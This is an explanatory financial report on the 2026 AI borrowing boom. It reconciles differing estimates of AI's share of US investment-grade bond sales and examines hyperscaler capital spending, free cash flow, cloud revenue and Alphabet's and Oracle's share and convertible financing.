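By mid-2026, published figures for AI's share of US investment-grade borrowing ran from about a tenth to nearly half, partly because they measured different things. The low figures compare borrowing by a handful of companies with all new bonds. The high ones count more borrowers, leave out banks' bonds or subtract the old bonds that companies repaid.

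### A record first half

Companies sold $1.219 trillion of US investment-grade bonds in the first half of 2026, 30% more than a year earlier and the most in any first half, according to BNY's *IG issuance shatters record as investors focus on quality*. Banks sold $378.2 billion of that, or 31%. There were seven sales of at least $25 billion, more than in the previous seven years combined. Five of them were by Oracle, Amazon, Meta, the chip company Nvidia and the rocket company SpaceX, which also builds AI data centers.

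Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds in June, helping set a record for that month. *AI Is Taking Over The Bond Market Too* (Farran, 2026) reports that the month's total had reached $175 billion by June 26, 60% more than a year earlier and above the total for June 2020, when interest rates were extremely low. Morgan Stanley's figures are higher, at $239 billion for June and $1.4 trillion for the year so far, according to The Corner's *Record corporate debt issuance of $1.4 trillion so far this year*. The bank probably counts more kinds of corporate debt. AI's share of the market therefore depends on the total used, since $162 billion of AI borrowing is 13.3% of BNY's total but 11.6% of Morgan Stanley's $1.4 trillion.

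Demand kept up with supply. Across the whole market, orders in the first half averaged about four times the amount sold, and the average new-issue concession was only about 3 basis points. Bankers thought sales for the full year could pass $2 trillion for the first time, according to Reuters' *Banks get creative and look further afield as AI-fueled debt soars*.

### From a tenth to 31%

In June, when the year's sales of dollar investment-grade bonds had just passed $1 trillion, The DESK's *Credit Commentary* put the hyperscaler and AI share at about 10%, or roughly $100 billion. The four hyperscalers' $107 billion of dollar bonds would account for all of that, so the figure probably includes few other AI borrowers.

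Vanguard put the five companies' share at 11% through the end of July. Chief Investment Officer also gives Vanguard's figures for earlier years: 4% in 2020 and 2021, 6% in 2022, 2% in 2023 and 2024, and 6% in 2025. The 2026 share was more than five times the 2023 share but less than twice the 2022 share.

BNY's 13.3% is for hyperscalers and SpaceX, although it seems to include Nvidia too. The bank counts $219 billion of their bonds in all currencies. Dealogic's $159 billion, Amazon's Canadian bonds and SpaceX's $25 billion add up to only about $194 billion, and Nvidia's sale equals the difference.

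Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX had sold $182 billion of dollar bonds in 2026 by July, according to a Bloomberg count cited by the trading platform Webull. That was almost 15% of all US investment-grade bond sales, up from less than $13 billion in the same period of 2025. The six companies accounted for more than half of the market's growth, though banks and other companies also borrowed more.

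At the end of June, Barclays put AI-related debt at close to 15% of bond sales, Reuters reports. This is a broader category, but it doesn't raise the share much, probably because many smaller AI borrowers sell high-yield bonds or borrow privately.

The Federal Reserve's 31% is much higher mainly because the Fed compares borrowing by companies in "advanced computing" with a smaller market, investment-grade sales by nonfinancial companies. Taking banks out of BNY's total leaves about $841 billion, which raises the share of the same $162 billion of technology bonds from 13.3% to 19%. Leaving out insurers and other financial companies would raise it further. The rest of the gap presumably comes from a wider list of borrowers and from sales after June, since the Fed's data run to October. The share was below 6% in 2023, according to Lichtenberg, but that was an unusually quiet year.

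### Where "nearly half" came from

The highest figure almost certainly comes from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. According to Batycka, in *AI is no longer just an equity story*, Slok published a chart on May 18 that put AI at 49% of net investment-grade (IG) issuance and 38% of net high-yield issuance so far in 2026. Net issuance subtracts the old bonds that companies repay. But Slok's accompanying text, which Kostov quotes in *AI Is Penetrating Every Corner of Financial Markets (Apollo)*, said "nearly half of all IG issuance", without the word "net". Anyone who read only that sentence would conclude that AI companies were selling nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds.

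AI borrowing's share of the US corporate bond market depends heavily on whether it is measured against total or net bond sales. Barclays expected US companies to sell $2.46 trillion of bonds in 2026 but to increase their debt by a net $945 billion, according to Quartz, because most of the money would replace old bonds. EconoTimes gives an estimate of about $368 billion for AI-related investment-grade bonds that year. That is 15% of total sales and, assuming the AI borrowers repay nothing, 39% of the net increase. They have few old bonds to repay, since most of them borrowed little before 2025.

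Slok's 49% also looks plausible for the months it covers. If net issuance had run at Barclays' pace evenly through the year, it would have reached about $350 billion by mid-May. Neuberger Berman's *How SpaceX and AI Spending Are Reshaping Investment Grade Credit* counts about $165 billion of investment-grade borrowing by hyperscalers, data center companies and chip makers by around June 1, which would be 47% of that $350 billion. The comparison is rough because companies tend to borrow more early in the year.

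Slok published the chart before Nvidia and SpaceX each sold $25 billion of bonds, so it cannot include those sales. Their combined $50 billion was about 29% of June's sales up to June 26. One $25 billion sale could have made up half of a single week's total, since the market averaged about $44 billion a week that month.

Net issuance is the better measure of how much extra money buyers have to find, because investors can use the cash from repaid bonds to buy new ones. AI's share of net issuance was already about 30% in 2025, according to an estimate by the asset manager Vontobel reported by Quartz. So "nearly half" fairly describes AI's share of the growth in debt, but not its share of all bond sales.

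| Counter | Period | Borrowers counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DESK | January to early June 2026 | Hyperscalers and AI | All dollar investment-grade sales | About 10% |
| Vanguard | January to July 2026 | Five hyperscalers | All US investment-grade sales | 11% |
| BNY | January to June 2026 | Hyperscalers and SpaceX, apparently with Nvidia | All US investment-grade sales | 13.3% |
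| Bloomberg | January to July 2026 | Four hyperscalers, Nvidia and SpaceX | All US investment-grade sales | Almost 15% |
| Barclays | To late June 2026 | AI-related borrowers | All US investment-grade sales | Approaching 15% |
| Vontobel | 2025 | AI-related borrowers | Net dollar investment-grade issuance | About 30% |
| Federal Reserve | January to October 2026 | Advanced computing | Nonfinancial investment-grade sales | About 31% |
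| Apollo | January to mid-May 2026 | AI-related borrowers | Net investment-grade issuance | 49% |

### AI's share of all outstanding bonds

Scott Schulte, who helps run investment-grade bond sales at Barclays, told Reuters that AI's share of recent sales was high but its share of all debt in investment-grade indexes was still very low. This is true of the largest borrowers. In July, Vanguard (2026) put the five hyperscalers and SpaceX at 13% of the year's new corporate bonds but only 4% of the investment-grade market. Companies have been selling bonds for decades, so even a record year changes the total slowly.

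Slok (2026) reports in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?* that hyperscalers' share of the US investment-grade index rose from 2.7% in July 2025 to 4.8% in August 2026, and estimates that it could approach 10% by 2030. If the share kept rising by about two percentage points a year, it would pass 10% during 2029, so the forecast doesn't require borrowing to speed up.

Other estimates of AI's share of outstanding debt are about three times as high. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Debt Now 15% of Corporate Bond Market, Creating New Concentration Risk* (2026) takes its 15% from a Morningstar podcast. This is a share of outstanding debt, unlike Barclays' 15%, which is a share of new bonds. JPMorgan put AI and data center companies at 14.5% of its own index of US bonds in January and expected their share to exceed 20% by 2030, according to City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market*.

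JPMorgan's group extends well beyond the five hyperscalers. In October 2025, when the group made up 14% of the index, JPMorgan counted $1.2 trillion of its debt, while all the debt on the hyperscalers' balance sheets was only about $420 billion. At least $780 billion must have come from other companies, and much of it probably dates from before the AI boom. Schulte's answer holds for the companies behind the record bond sales, but an investor worried about everything that depends on AI spending has reason to prefer JPMorgan's wider count.

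Whether AI has overtaken banks as the biggest part of the bond market depends on the same choice. JPMorgan's AI group had passed US banks in its index by October 2025. In the Bloomberg US Corporate Index, banks still made up about 21% in June 2026 and the whole technology sector about 10%, according to Neuberger Berman.

### What ordinary bond funds now hold

Based on the index weights Slok gives, someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the US investment-grade index was lending about $2,700 to hyperscalers in July 2025 and about $4,800 thirteen months later. The fund had to buy the new bonds to keep matching the index. Hyperscaler debt would be a smaller share of many broad bond funds, because they also own a lot of government debt.

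The same saver may already own these companies' shares. Baynes (2026), in *Economics and markets*, writes that Vanguard expected AI companies to produce more than half of US earnings growth in 2026 and 2027. Baynes adds that bonds might protect savers somewhat less if AI-related shares and bonds fell together. Farran warns that savers could lose money on both.

Suppose a saver has $60,000 in global shares and $40,000 in US corporate bonds. Before the borrowing began, the five hyperscalers made up close to 20% of the world's stock market value, so about $12,000 of the saver's shares would be in those companies. The saver's holding of their bonds has risen from $1,080 to $1,920. If their stock prices fell by a third, the saver would lose $4,000. If the yields on their bonds rose by a full percentage point at the same time, and the bonds had a duration of 10, the saver would lose about another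 $190. The saver is exposed to the same companies through both shares and bonds, but most of the risk is still in the shares. The bonds would add much more risk if an AI slump also widened spreads for the many other companies in JPMorgan's group.

Neuberger Berman argues the opposite, that hyperscaler bonds help investors diversify because bond indexes used to contain so little of these companies' debt. This is convincing for an insurer that owns mostly bonds and has a lot of its money in banks, but less so for a saver who already has a fifth of their stock portfolio in the same five companies.

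Tracker funds also end up with longer bonds. AI-related companies accounted for nearly 40% of new longer-term investment-grade bonds, according to Slok (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Expanding the Role of Private IG*. So far the effect on a whole index is small. If hyperscaler bonds had an average duration of 11 and all other bonds 7, the rise in hyperscalers' weight from 2.7% to 4.8% would lift the index's duration by less than 0.1, and a one-percentage-point rise in yields would cost the fund an extra 0.08% of its value. But BNY found that investors cut their holdings of long bonds between April and June as yields rose, and a fund that must match its index can't do that.

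This borrowing does not mean the companies are likely to default. Even after the new bonds, most hyperscalers' debt will be only 0.4 to 0.7 times a year's earnings, compared with almost three times for the average investment-grade company, according to figures from the asset manager M&G reported by Quartz. Oracle and SpaceX, both rated BBB, are weaker. Baynes is more concerned that spreads were close to historic lows, so investors earned little extra for putting more of their money into a few companies.

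### Limits on a single borrower

Managers who choose their own bonds face a different problem, because many funds cap how much they can lend to one company. A $20 billion fund with a limit of 2% per borrower can own at most $400 million of Amazon's bonds. If it already has $350 million, it can order only $50 million at Amazon's next sale, even if the manager thinks the price is excellent. Amazon then has to find buyers with more room or offer a higher yield.

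Such limits take effect sooner when a few companies do most of the borrowing. In another projection, reported by Quartz, Slok estimated that paying for just 20% of AI capital spending with investment-grade bonds would make Amazon one of the three largest borrowers in the index. The other four hyperscalers would be in the top ten, with Google rising from 67th to eighth.

Slok also thinks AI companies could support more than $2 trillion of additional investment-grade debt, but that public bond markets may be able to absorb less than $1 trillion of it through 2030 because of limits on concentration and ratings. The rest would have to come from private lenders. Those limits are real, but Apollo is one of the private lenders that would gain from this shift, so its estimate deserves some caution.

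OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* estimates that nine large technology companies would need to sell an average of about $410 billion of bonds a year from 2026 to 2030 if they paid for half of their planned capital spending that way. That is 15% of the bonds that companies worldwide have typically sold in a year. Half is a high assumption. If the share were one-third, as Goldman Sachs assumed for the five hyperscalers in 2026, the figure would be about 10%.

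A manager who knew the dates and sizes of these sales could sell other bonds in advance to make room. But by October, credit strategists were complaining that AI borrowers gave investors too little warning, according to *AI bond deluge tests credit market's appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026).

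## June 2026: spending compared with cash flow and AI revenue

The $159 billion of bonds sold by early June equaled about a fifth of what the five companies planned to spend in 2026 on data centers and other long-lasting assets. Most of the rest had to come from their own businesses. By then, planned spending had grown to almost as much as all the cash analysts expected those businesses to bring in.

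### How much the companies planned to spend

June estimates of spending ranged from about $670 billion to $775 billion, partly because the lower ones leave out Oracle. Goldfarb's $670 billion and Morgan Stanley's $700 billion cover Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, while Goldman Sachs's $750 billion also includes Oracle. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscaler hybrids* (2026) gives $775 billion for all five, up from roughly $448 billion in 2025. This matches the top of the range for the company plans it lists, which total $745 billion to $775 billion, or $695 billion to $725 billion without Oracle.

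The companies have revised most of these plans since.

| $ billion | Plan as of June 2026 | Latest plan, end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 180–190 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 190 | About 170 |
| Meta | 125–145 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 50 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) |
| Total | 745–775 | 810–835 |

GlobalCapital's list seems to have swapped the figures for Amazon and Alphabet, which doesn't change the total. Amazon announced its $200 billion plan in February and raised it to $220 billion in July (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Alphabet's plan was $180 billion to $190 billion until July (Axios, *What worried investors about Alphabet*, 2026).

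About two thirds of the increase in the total comes from Oracle, whose new figure covers a later year. Wallstreetcn reports that Oracle expects to pay no more than $70 billion of that figure in net cash. In some of its newer contracts, customers pay in advance or supply their own hardware.

Microsoft is the only company whose figure fell from the one in GlobalCapital's list, which was $190 billion. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that it would spend about $170 billion in calendar 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Late deliveries of computing capacity from outside suppliers had held spending in the September quarter to $45.2 billion, below Microsoft's forecast of more than $50 billion. GlobalCapital's figure may also have been for Microsoft's fiscal year, which ends in June.

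The companies don't all measure capital spending the same way. Only $39.4 billion of Microsoft's $45.2 billion was cash, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Meta includes some lease payments, and Amazon's plan covers robots and satellites as well as data centers. The totals therefore slightly overstate spending on AI, and a $25 billion difference between two of them means little.

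### Why they borrow when cash flow covers the spending

Murugaboopathy reports that Goldman expected the five companies' operations to generate about $778 billion in cash in 2026, so capital spending of $750 billion would use 96% of it. Bank of America expected capital spending to use 90%, up from 65% in 2025. On either forecast, the group as a whole could pay for its new data centers without borrowing.

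Yet Goldman also expected the five to sell about $250 billion of bonds, equal to a third of their capital spending. Added to the $28 billion of operating cash left after capital spending, that would give them $278 billion for other purposes. *Big Tech's $750 Billion AI Debt Binge* (Ehsan, 2026) says the bond market was funding most of the build-out, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

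Part of the explanation is that Microsoft's spare cash can't pay for Oracle's data centers. Oracle's free cash flow was about −$23.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, and Amazon's was −$42.4 billion in the 12 months to September. If both ran the same deficits in 2026, they would have to find $66 billion between them, even if a combined surplus of about $94 billion at the other three companies left the group with Goldman's $28 billion.

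The companies also pay their shareholders. Alphabet (2026) declared a quarterly dividend of $0.22 per share in July, which costs it roughly $2.7 billion a quarter. Buybacks are easier to stop than dividends, and Alphabet bought back no shares in the September quarter. Other payments also don't count as capital spending, such as repaying old bonds or Amazon's planned investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

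Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, according to Rivkin's *Alphabet Inc (GOOG:NASDAQ)*. That was enough for more than a year of capital spending at its latest pace, but it still sold $28.7 billion of notes over the next three months. Alphabet had already warned investors that spending would rise significantly in 2027, so it was probably borrowing ahead of need, as Meta had in October 2025.

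### Free cash flow from April to September 2026

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since the company went public in 2004 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). By the end of October, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had also reported negative free cash flow.

| $ billion | Period in 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Spending as share of cash flow |
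|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | April to June | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 | 115% |
| Alphabet | July to September | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 121% |
| Amazon | 12 months to September | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 125% |
| Meta | July to September | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 106% |
| Oracle | June to August | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 123% |

Alphabet reported a second-quarter profit of $112 billion, but 69% of it came from increases in the value of its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet had not sold those stakes, so the gains brought in no cash to pay for data centers.

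In the third quarter, Alphabet's operating income rose 30% while its operating cash flow fell 13%. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, attributes most of the gap to working capital, the money a business ties up in items such as inventory and unpaid bills. Working capital used $17.4 billion, without which free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8 billion. Some of that money may come back soon, because Alphabet had begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips and seems to have been stocking up on them. But capital spending had risen for four quarters in a row, and the company needed to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December to meet its plan.

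Amazon (2026) attributes its deficit mainly to a $94.8 billion increase in purchases of property and equipment. It ran the deficit even though its operating cash flow grew 29%. Its capital spending was $75.9 billion in the September quarter, a pace of more than $300 billion a year, and it expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026.

Meta had the smallest deficit, and AI was only part of the cause. Legal settlements also reduced its cash, according to Gerut (2026) in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

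Oracle's operations brought in about $23 billion in cash during the quarter, more than its entire revenue of $19.3 billion, according to the company filing summarized in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). Customers were most likely paying for computing power in advance. Advance payments help Oracle build now, but it will have to deliver that computing power later without being paid again.

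Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027. It would need a very large surplus to outweigh the other four companies' deficits, so Goldman's forecast that the group would take in more than it spent now looks optimistic.

### What counts as AI revenue

In June, Goldfarb compared the four companies' $670 billion of spending with the sales of one AI developer, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic was on course to double its revenue to $10.9 billion in the second quarter and, at least for a while, to take in more than it cost to train and run its models. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $44 billion, or 6.5% of the four companies' spending.

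That percentage is a poor measure of whether the spending pays off, because it compares $670 billion of equipment that will work for years with one year of Anthropic's sales. Those sales, $44 billion, leave out revenue from OpenAI, Google's Gemini and all the ordinary businesses that rent AI chips. Adding them to the cloud companies' revenue would count some money twice, because Anthropic passes much of its income on to those companies. Herrera reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft alone between November 2026 and May 2033.

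Cloud revenue is closer to what the hyperscalers themselves earn from the new data centers.

| Cloud business | Latest quarterly revenue ($ billion) | Growth over a year | Increase ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 46.0 | 39% | 13.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 10.8 |
| Google Cloud | 31 | About 100% | About 15.5 |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | 7.4 | 121% | 4.0 |
| Total | 118 | 58% | 43 |

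The Azure figure comes from *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026), and the Google Cloud figure comes from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Together, the four businesses were earning $43 billion more per quarter than a year earlier, or about $173 billion more per year.

Not all of that growth comes from AI, since these businesses also rent out ordinary storage and databases, and Google Cloud now sells chips. Cloud revenue also leaves out any advertising revenue that AI adds. Meta spent $34.9 billion on capital projects in the September quarter, while advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Its revenue was 26% higher than a year earlier, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from better AI.

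### What $100 billion of data centers costs per year

Suppose a company spends $65 billion on chips that last five years and $35 billion on buildings that last 25. It borrows a third of the $100 billion at 6% and pays the rest from its own cash.

The chips cost $13 billion a year, because they lose a fifth of their original value each year. The buildings cost $1.4 billion a year and the interest is $2 billion, for a total of $16.4 billion a year before electricity and staff.

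| $ billion per year | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 21.7 | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| Buildings | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Interest | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 25.1 | 16.4 | 12.7 |

The company's yearly cost depends far more on how long the chips last than on the interest rate. An interest rate of 7% instead of 6% would add about $0.3 billion a year, while a chip life of four years instead of five would add $3.25 billion.

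The split between chips and buildings also matters, though less. About 60% of Alphabet's planned spending is for servers, according to S&P Global (2026), while roughly three quarters of Microsoft's latest spending went on short-lived equipment. If three quarters of the spending in the example went on chips, the total would be $18 billion. The example also assigns no cost to the company's own $67 billion. If shareholders wanted a return of just 6% on that money, the data centers would have to earn another $4 billion a year.

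For the five companies' total spending of about $1.2 trillion in 2025 and 2026, the five-year version gives a cost of roughly $200 billion a year. The $173 billion of extra cloud revenue doesn't cover that, even before power and staff. But some of the equipment was not yet running, some replaces older machines, and Meta's and Google's advertising businesses use much of it. The comparison suggests that cloud revenue has to keep growing quickly for the spending to pay off. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

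So far, the companies have deducted little of this spending from their profits. Alphabet's depreciation, the charge for assets wearing out, was $8.4 billion in the September quarter, up 49%, while its capital spending rose 114%. On the example's assumptions, a year of spending at that quarter's pace would eventually add about $7.4 billion to quarterly depreciation.

Oracle has given some evidence that chips can stay useful for longer than three years. It said in September that it had renewed or resold every AI chip (GPU) contract that expired that quarter at prices 20% above the original ones, though most of the chips were at least four years old. Almost 98% of its GPUs were in use. This is encouraging for lenders, but customers will pay well for old chips when they can't get new ones. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 GPUs in the same quarter, and nobody knows what those will rent for in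 2030, when newer chips may do the same work with much less electricity.

### The case that the companies are building too much

Jordan Chalfin, an analyst at CreditSights, told Goldfarb that "overbuild risk isn't going away." Ayako Yoshioka, an investment strategist at Wealth Enhancement, thought companies would probably build too much eventually and share prices would then fall, but saw little reason to bet against the boom yet. Plans on this scale are also hard to reverse. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031.

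Some of the demand comes from customers that the cloud companies have funded. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI startup, and the startup spends it all on that company's cloud, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue that was paid for with its own money. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and OpenAI and rents computing power to both. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic. If one of these developers got into trouble, its backers could lose a large customer while their stakes in it also fell in value.

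It is unclear how much of the cloud companies' growth depends on such investments. Anthropic's rising sales to businesses suggest that it now pays a good part of its cloud bills with its customers' money. Ehsan counts Nvidia's $119 billion of supply commitments as vendor financing, which is a seller's financial support for its own buyers. But supply commitments are normally orders a company places with its suppliers, so they are weak evidence for the worry.

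Earlier building booms have gone wrong. The Journal compared the AI spending to the railroad expansion of the 1850s, which ended in the financial panic of 1857 and the ruin of several railroad companies. In the late 1990s, American telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products. Demand grew more slowly than expected, and WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the biggest builders, went bankrupt in 2002.

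The hyperscalers are in a much better position than the telecom builders were. Goldfarb notes that many of today's borrowers are very profitable, and Alphabet or Amazon could survive losing most of its AI investment. Oracle is more like the telecom builders because it has less cash and is building for a few large customers.

AI is worse in one respect, though. Trains kept running on the bankrupt companies' tracks, and the unused fiber later carried cheap internet traffic. After an AI slump, the buildings and power connections would still be valuable, but the chips, which account for $65 billion of every $100 billion in the example above, would be old within a few years.

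### The case that customers will pay for it

Defenders of the spending can point to orders customers have already signed. Microsoft had $677 billion in such orders at the end of September, 73% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). Oracle had $664 billion and Amazon's cloud business $578 billion. Google Cloud had $514 billion at mid-year, according to Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows*. Together the four had $2.4 trillion, about three times the five companies' spending plans for the year.

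These orders make the build-out less speculative than building railroads across empty land. Oracle expects about half of its orders to become revenue within 36 months. That would be around $110 billion a year, compared with the $90 billion or more it expects from its whole business in the current fiscal year. Hood said in October that demand for Microsoft's cloud still exceeded supply, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as the company could install it.

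But Microsoft's total includes ordinary software contracts, and several of the largest orders come from the same few AI developers. If OpenAI could not pay Oracle, it might well be unable to pay Amazon either, so the four totals carry some of the same risk.

The other defense is that profits have grown. In *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, Brill (2026) calculates that the hyperscalers' debt rose by $365 billion between the end of 2024 and late 2026, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) rose by $323 billion. Brill runs North American investment-grade bonds at the asset manager Invesco, which may own some of this debt.

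The companies owe the debt once, but the earnings come in every year, which makes the comparison look even better for lenders. The companies added only about $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of yearly earnings, while the average investment-grade company has almost $3 of debt per dollar of yearly earnings. This is strong evidence that the Big Tech companies can repay their bonds.

It is much weaker evidence that the data centers are worth what they cost, because EBITDA leaves out depreciation, the largest cost in the example above. On the same assumptions, the $1.2 trillion of spending in 2025 and 2026 will eventually add about $176 billion a year in depreciation, more than half of the $323 billion. The earnings also include profits from advertising, shopping and software that would have grown without any new AI chips.

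Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, and expects the companies to need less borrowing starting in 2028. The forecast assumes that spending will grow more slowly and that EBITDA will grow by 30% a year, which would more than double it between 2026 and 2029. Even so, Invesco is holding back some of its cash because it expects the companies' bonds to get cheaper.

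## June 2026: share sales, stock market listings and Nvidia's bonds

By June 10, the five companies had raised $255 billion in 2026 from bonds and new shares, more than twice their total for all of 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence data reported by Axios. That is $96 billion more than Dealogic's total for their bonds alone, and most of the difference seems to come from Alphabet.

The $255 billion total probably includes shares that Alphabet had not yet sold. In early June, Alphabet sold about $50 billion of shares and share-like securities and set up a program to sell another $40 billion later. With a $5 billion Oracle deal, these add up to $95 billion. Without the unsold shares, the total would be about $215 billion, still far above the 2025 total.

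### Alphabet's $85 billion share sale

On June 1, Alphabet (2026) announced that it would raise $80 billion to help pay for AI data centers and chips. It raised the total to $84.75 billion the next day because investors wanted more than it had offered. The banks then used their option to buy extra securities, bringing the total to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026).

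| $ billion | Announced June 1 | Final size | Sold by June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares, sold to the public | 15 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Preferred shares that become ordinary shares in 2029 | 15 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary shares, sold to Berkshire Hathaway | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary shares, to be sold gradually | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 80 | 90 | 50 |

Berkshire Hathaway, the investment group that Warren Buffett built, paid $351.81 for each Class A share, about 1% less than the public paid. After fees, Alphabet received $49.6 billion from the first three parts, according to a filing by Alphabet (2026).

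According to Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026), the $40 billion part is an "at-the-market" program, in which a company sells new shares on the open market from time to time. Rijo reports that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares between July and September, most likely through this program, which would leave about $28 billion. Alphabet's Class A shares closed at $283.82 on October 29, a fifth below the public price in June, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Raising $28 billion would take about 99 million shares at the October price, compared with 79 million at the June price.

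Alphabet expected to use about $30 billion of the program for taxes on its employees' 2026 stock awards. If an employee is due 100 shares and owes 40% tax, Alphabet hands over 60 shares and pays the tax in cash. Under the program, it also sells about 40 new shares to recover that cash. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* calls this an administrative change and argues that only $50 billion of the original $80 billion matters to investors. That seems too generous, because Alphabet can spend the recovered cash on data centers, and the share count rises by 100 instead of 60.

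The preferred shares are a cross between shares and debt. According to Alphabet's (2026) pricing announcement, each $1,000 of them pays 6.25% a year until May 2029 and then turns into ordinary shares. The number of ordinary shares depends on the share price at the time.

| Class A share price in 2029 | $250 | $400 | $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares received per $1,000 | 2.816 | 2.5 | 2.252 |
| Value of those shares | $704 | $1,000 | $1,351 |

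Holders bear the full loss if Alphabet's share price falls below about $355, and gain from a rise only above about $444. In return, they collect roughly $184 in dividends over the three years for each $1,000 invested, compared with about $7 on ordinary shares. Alphabet pays about $1.2 billion a year for this money but never has to repay it. It also spent $1 billion on "capped calls", contracts under which banks will give it shares in 2029 if the price has risen enough, which would offset some of the new shares it has to issue.

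### What shares cost compared with bonds

New shares leave existing owners with a smaller percentage of future profits, which investors call dilution. If Alphabet completes the program at June's prices, the whole package will add about 250 million shares, or 2%, to the 12.15 billion it already had. Morningstar also calculates 2%, but puts the effective figure below 1% after allowing for the capped calls and the employee taxes.

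Berkshire paid $10 billion for about 0.23% of Alphabet. At the second quarter's pace, Alphabet's operations earn about $132 billion a year after tax, excluding investment gains. If Alphabet had instead raised the $10 billion by selling bonds at 5.75%, the coupon on its 40-year bond from February, it would have paid $575 million a year in interest, or $454 million after the tax deduction.

| $ million per year | Profit halves | Profit stays the same | Profit doubles |
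|---|---|---|---|
| Berkshire's slice of the profit | 155 | 310 | 620 |
| Interest on bonds, after tax | 454 | 454 | 454 |

Debt is supposed to cost about half as much as equity, but selling shares to Berkshire looks cheaper than borrowing at first. Alphabet's operating income had grown 30% in a year, and at that rate Berkshire's share of it would exceed the interest on the debt in less than two years and then keep growing.

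Existing shareholders do better with bonds if AI pays off and with new shares if it disappoints. This may be why investors often treat a share sale as bad news. Alphabet's shares fell 4% after it announced its sale, cutting the company's value by roughly $170 billion, about twice what it planned to raise. Morningstar called the drop an overreaction.

Alphabet explained that it wanted to fund its spending in a balanced way. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that it aimed to keep one of the strongest balance sheets in the world, according to Alphabet's transcript (2026). The company had $127 billion in cash and securities at the end of March. Its debt had reached just over $100 billion by June, after it borrowed about $20 billion in the spring.

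Alphabet could have borrowed the $50 billion instead of selling shares. Its debt would have risen to about $150 billion, less than the $174 billion its operations had brought in over the previous year. The more convincing reason for the sale is that it expected to spend more in 2027. Selling shares leaves more room to borrow later. It also raises some of the money from investors who don't buy bonds, which helps because many bond funds limit how much they lend to one company.

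### Oracle's shares and the market for convertible bonds

Oracle had less choice about selling shares. In June, according to *Wall Street Is Rushing to Fund the AI Bonanza*, it still planned to issue at least $20 billion of new shares, consistent with the plan it announced in February. Its bonds were trading more like the best junk bonds than like investment-grade debt, so borrowing another $20 billion instead would have been expensive and might have lost Oracle its investment-grade rating. Shareholders seem to have accepted the plan, since the stock was up 8.7% for the year.

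Oracle's $5 billion deal was part of a boom in convertibles. A convertible bond pays interest, and its owner can swap it for a fixed number of the company's shares. Suppose a company whose shares cost $100 sells a five-year convertible bond for $1,000, with a 1% coupon and the right to swap it for eight shares.

- If the shares reach $150, the investor swaps the bond for shares worth $1,200.
- If they fall to $80, eight shares are worth only $640, so the investor keeps the bond and gets $1,000 back.

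If the company would have paid 5% on an ordinary bond, the convertible saves it $40 a year, or $200 over five years. At a share price of $150, it loses that $200 by handing over shares worth $1,200 to settle a $1,000 debt. Above that price, the ordinary bond would have been cheaper. Convertibles suit companies that want to keep interest payments low while they build data centers, and investors who want some of the gains from AI without owning shares outright.

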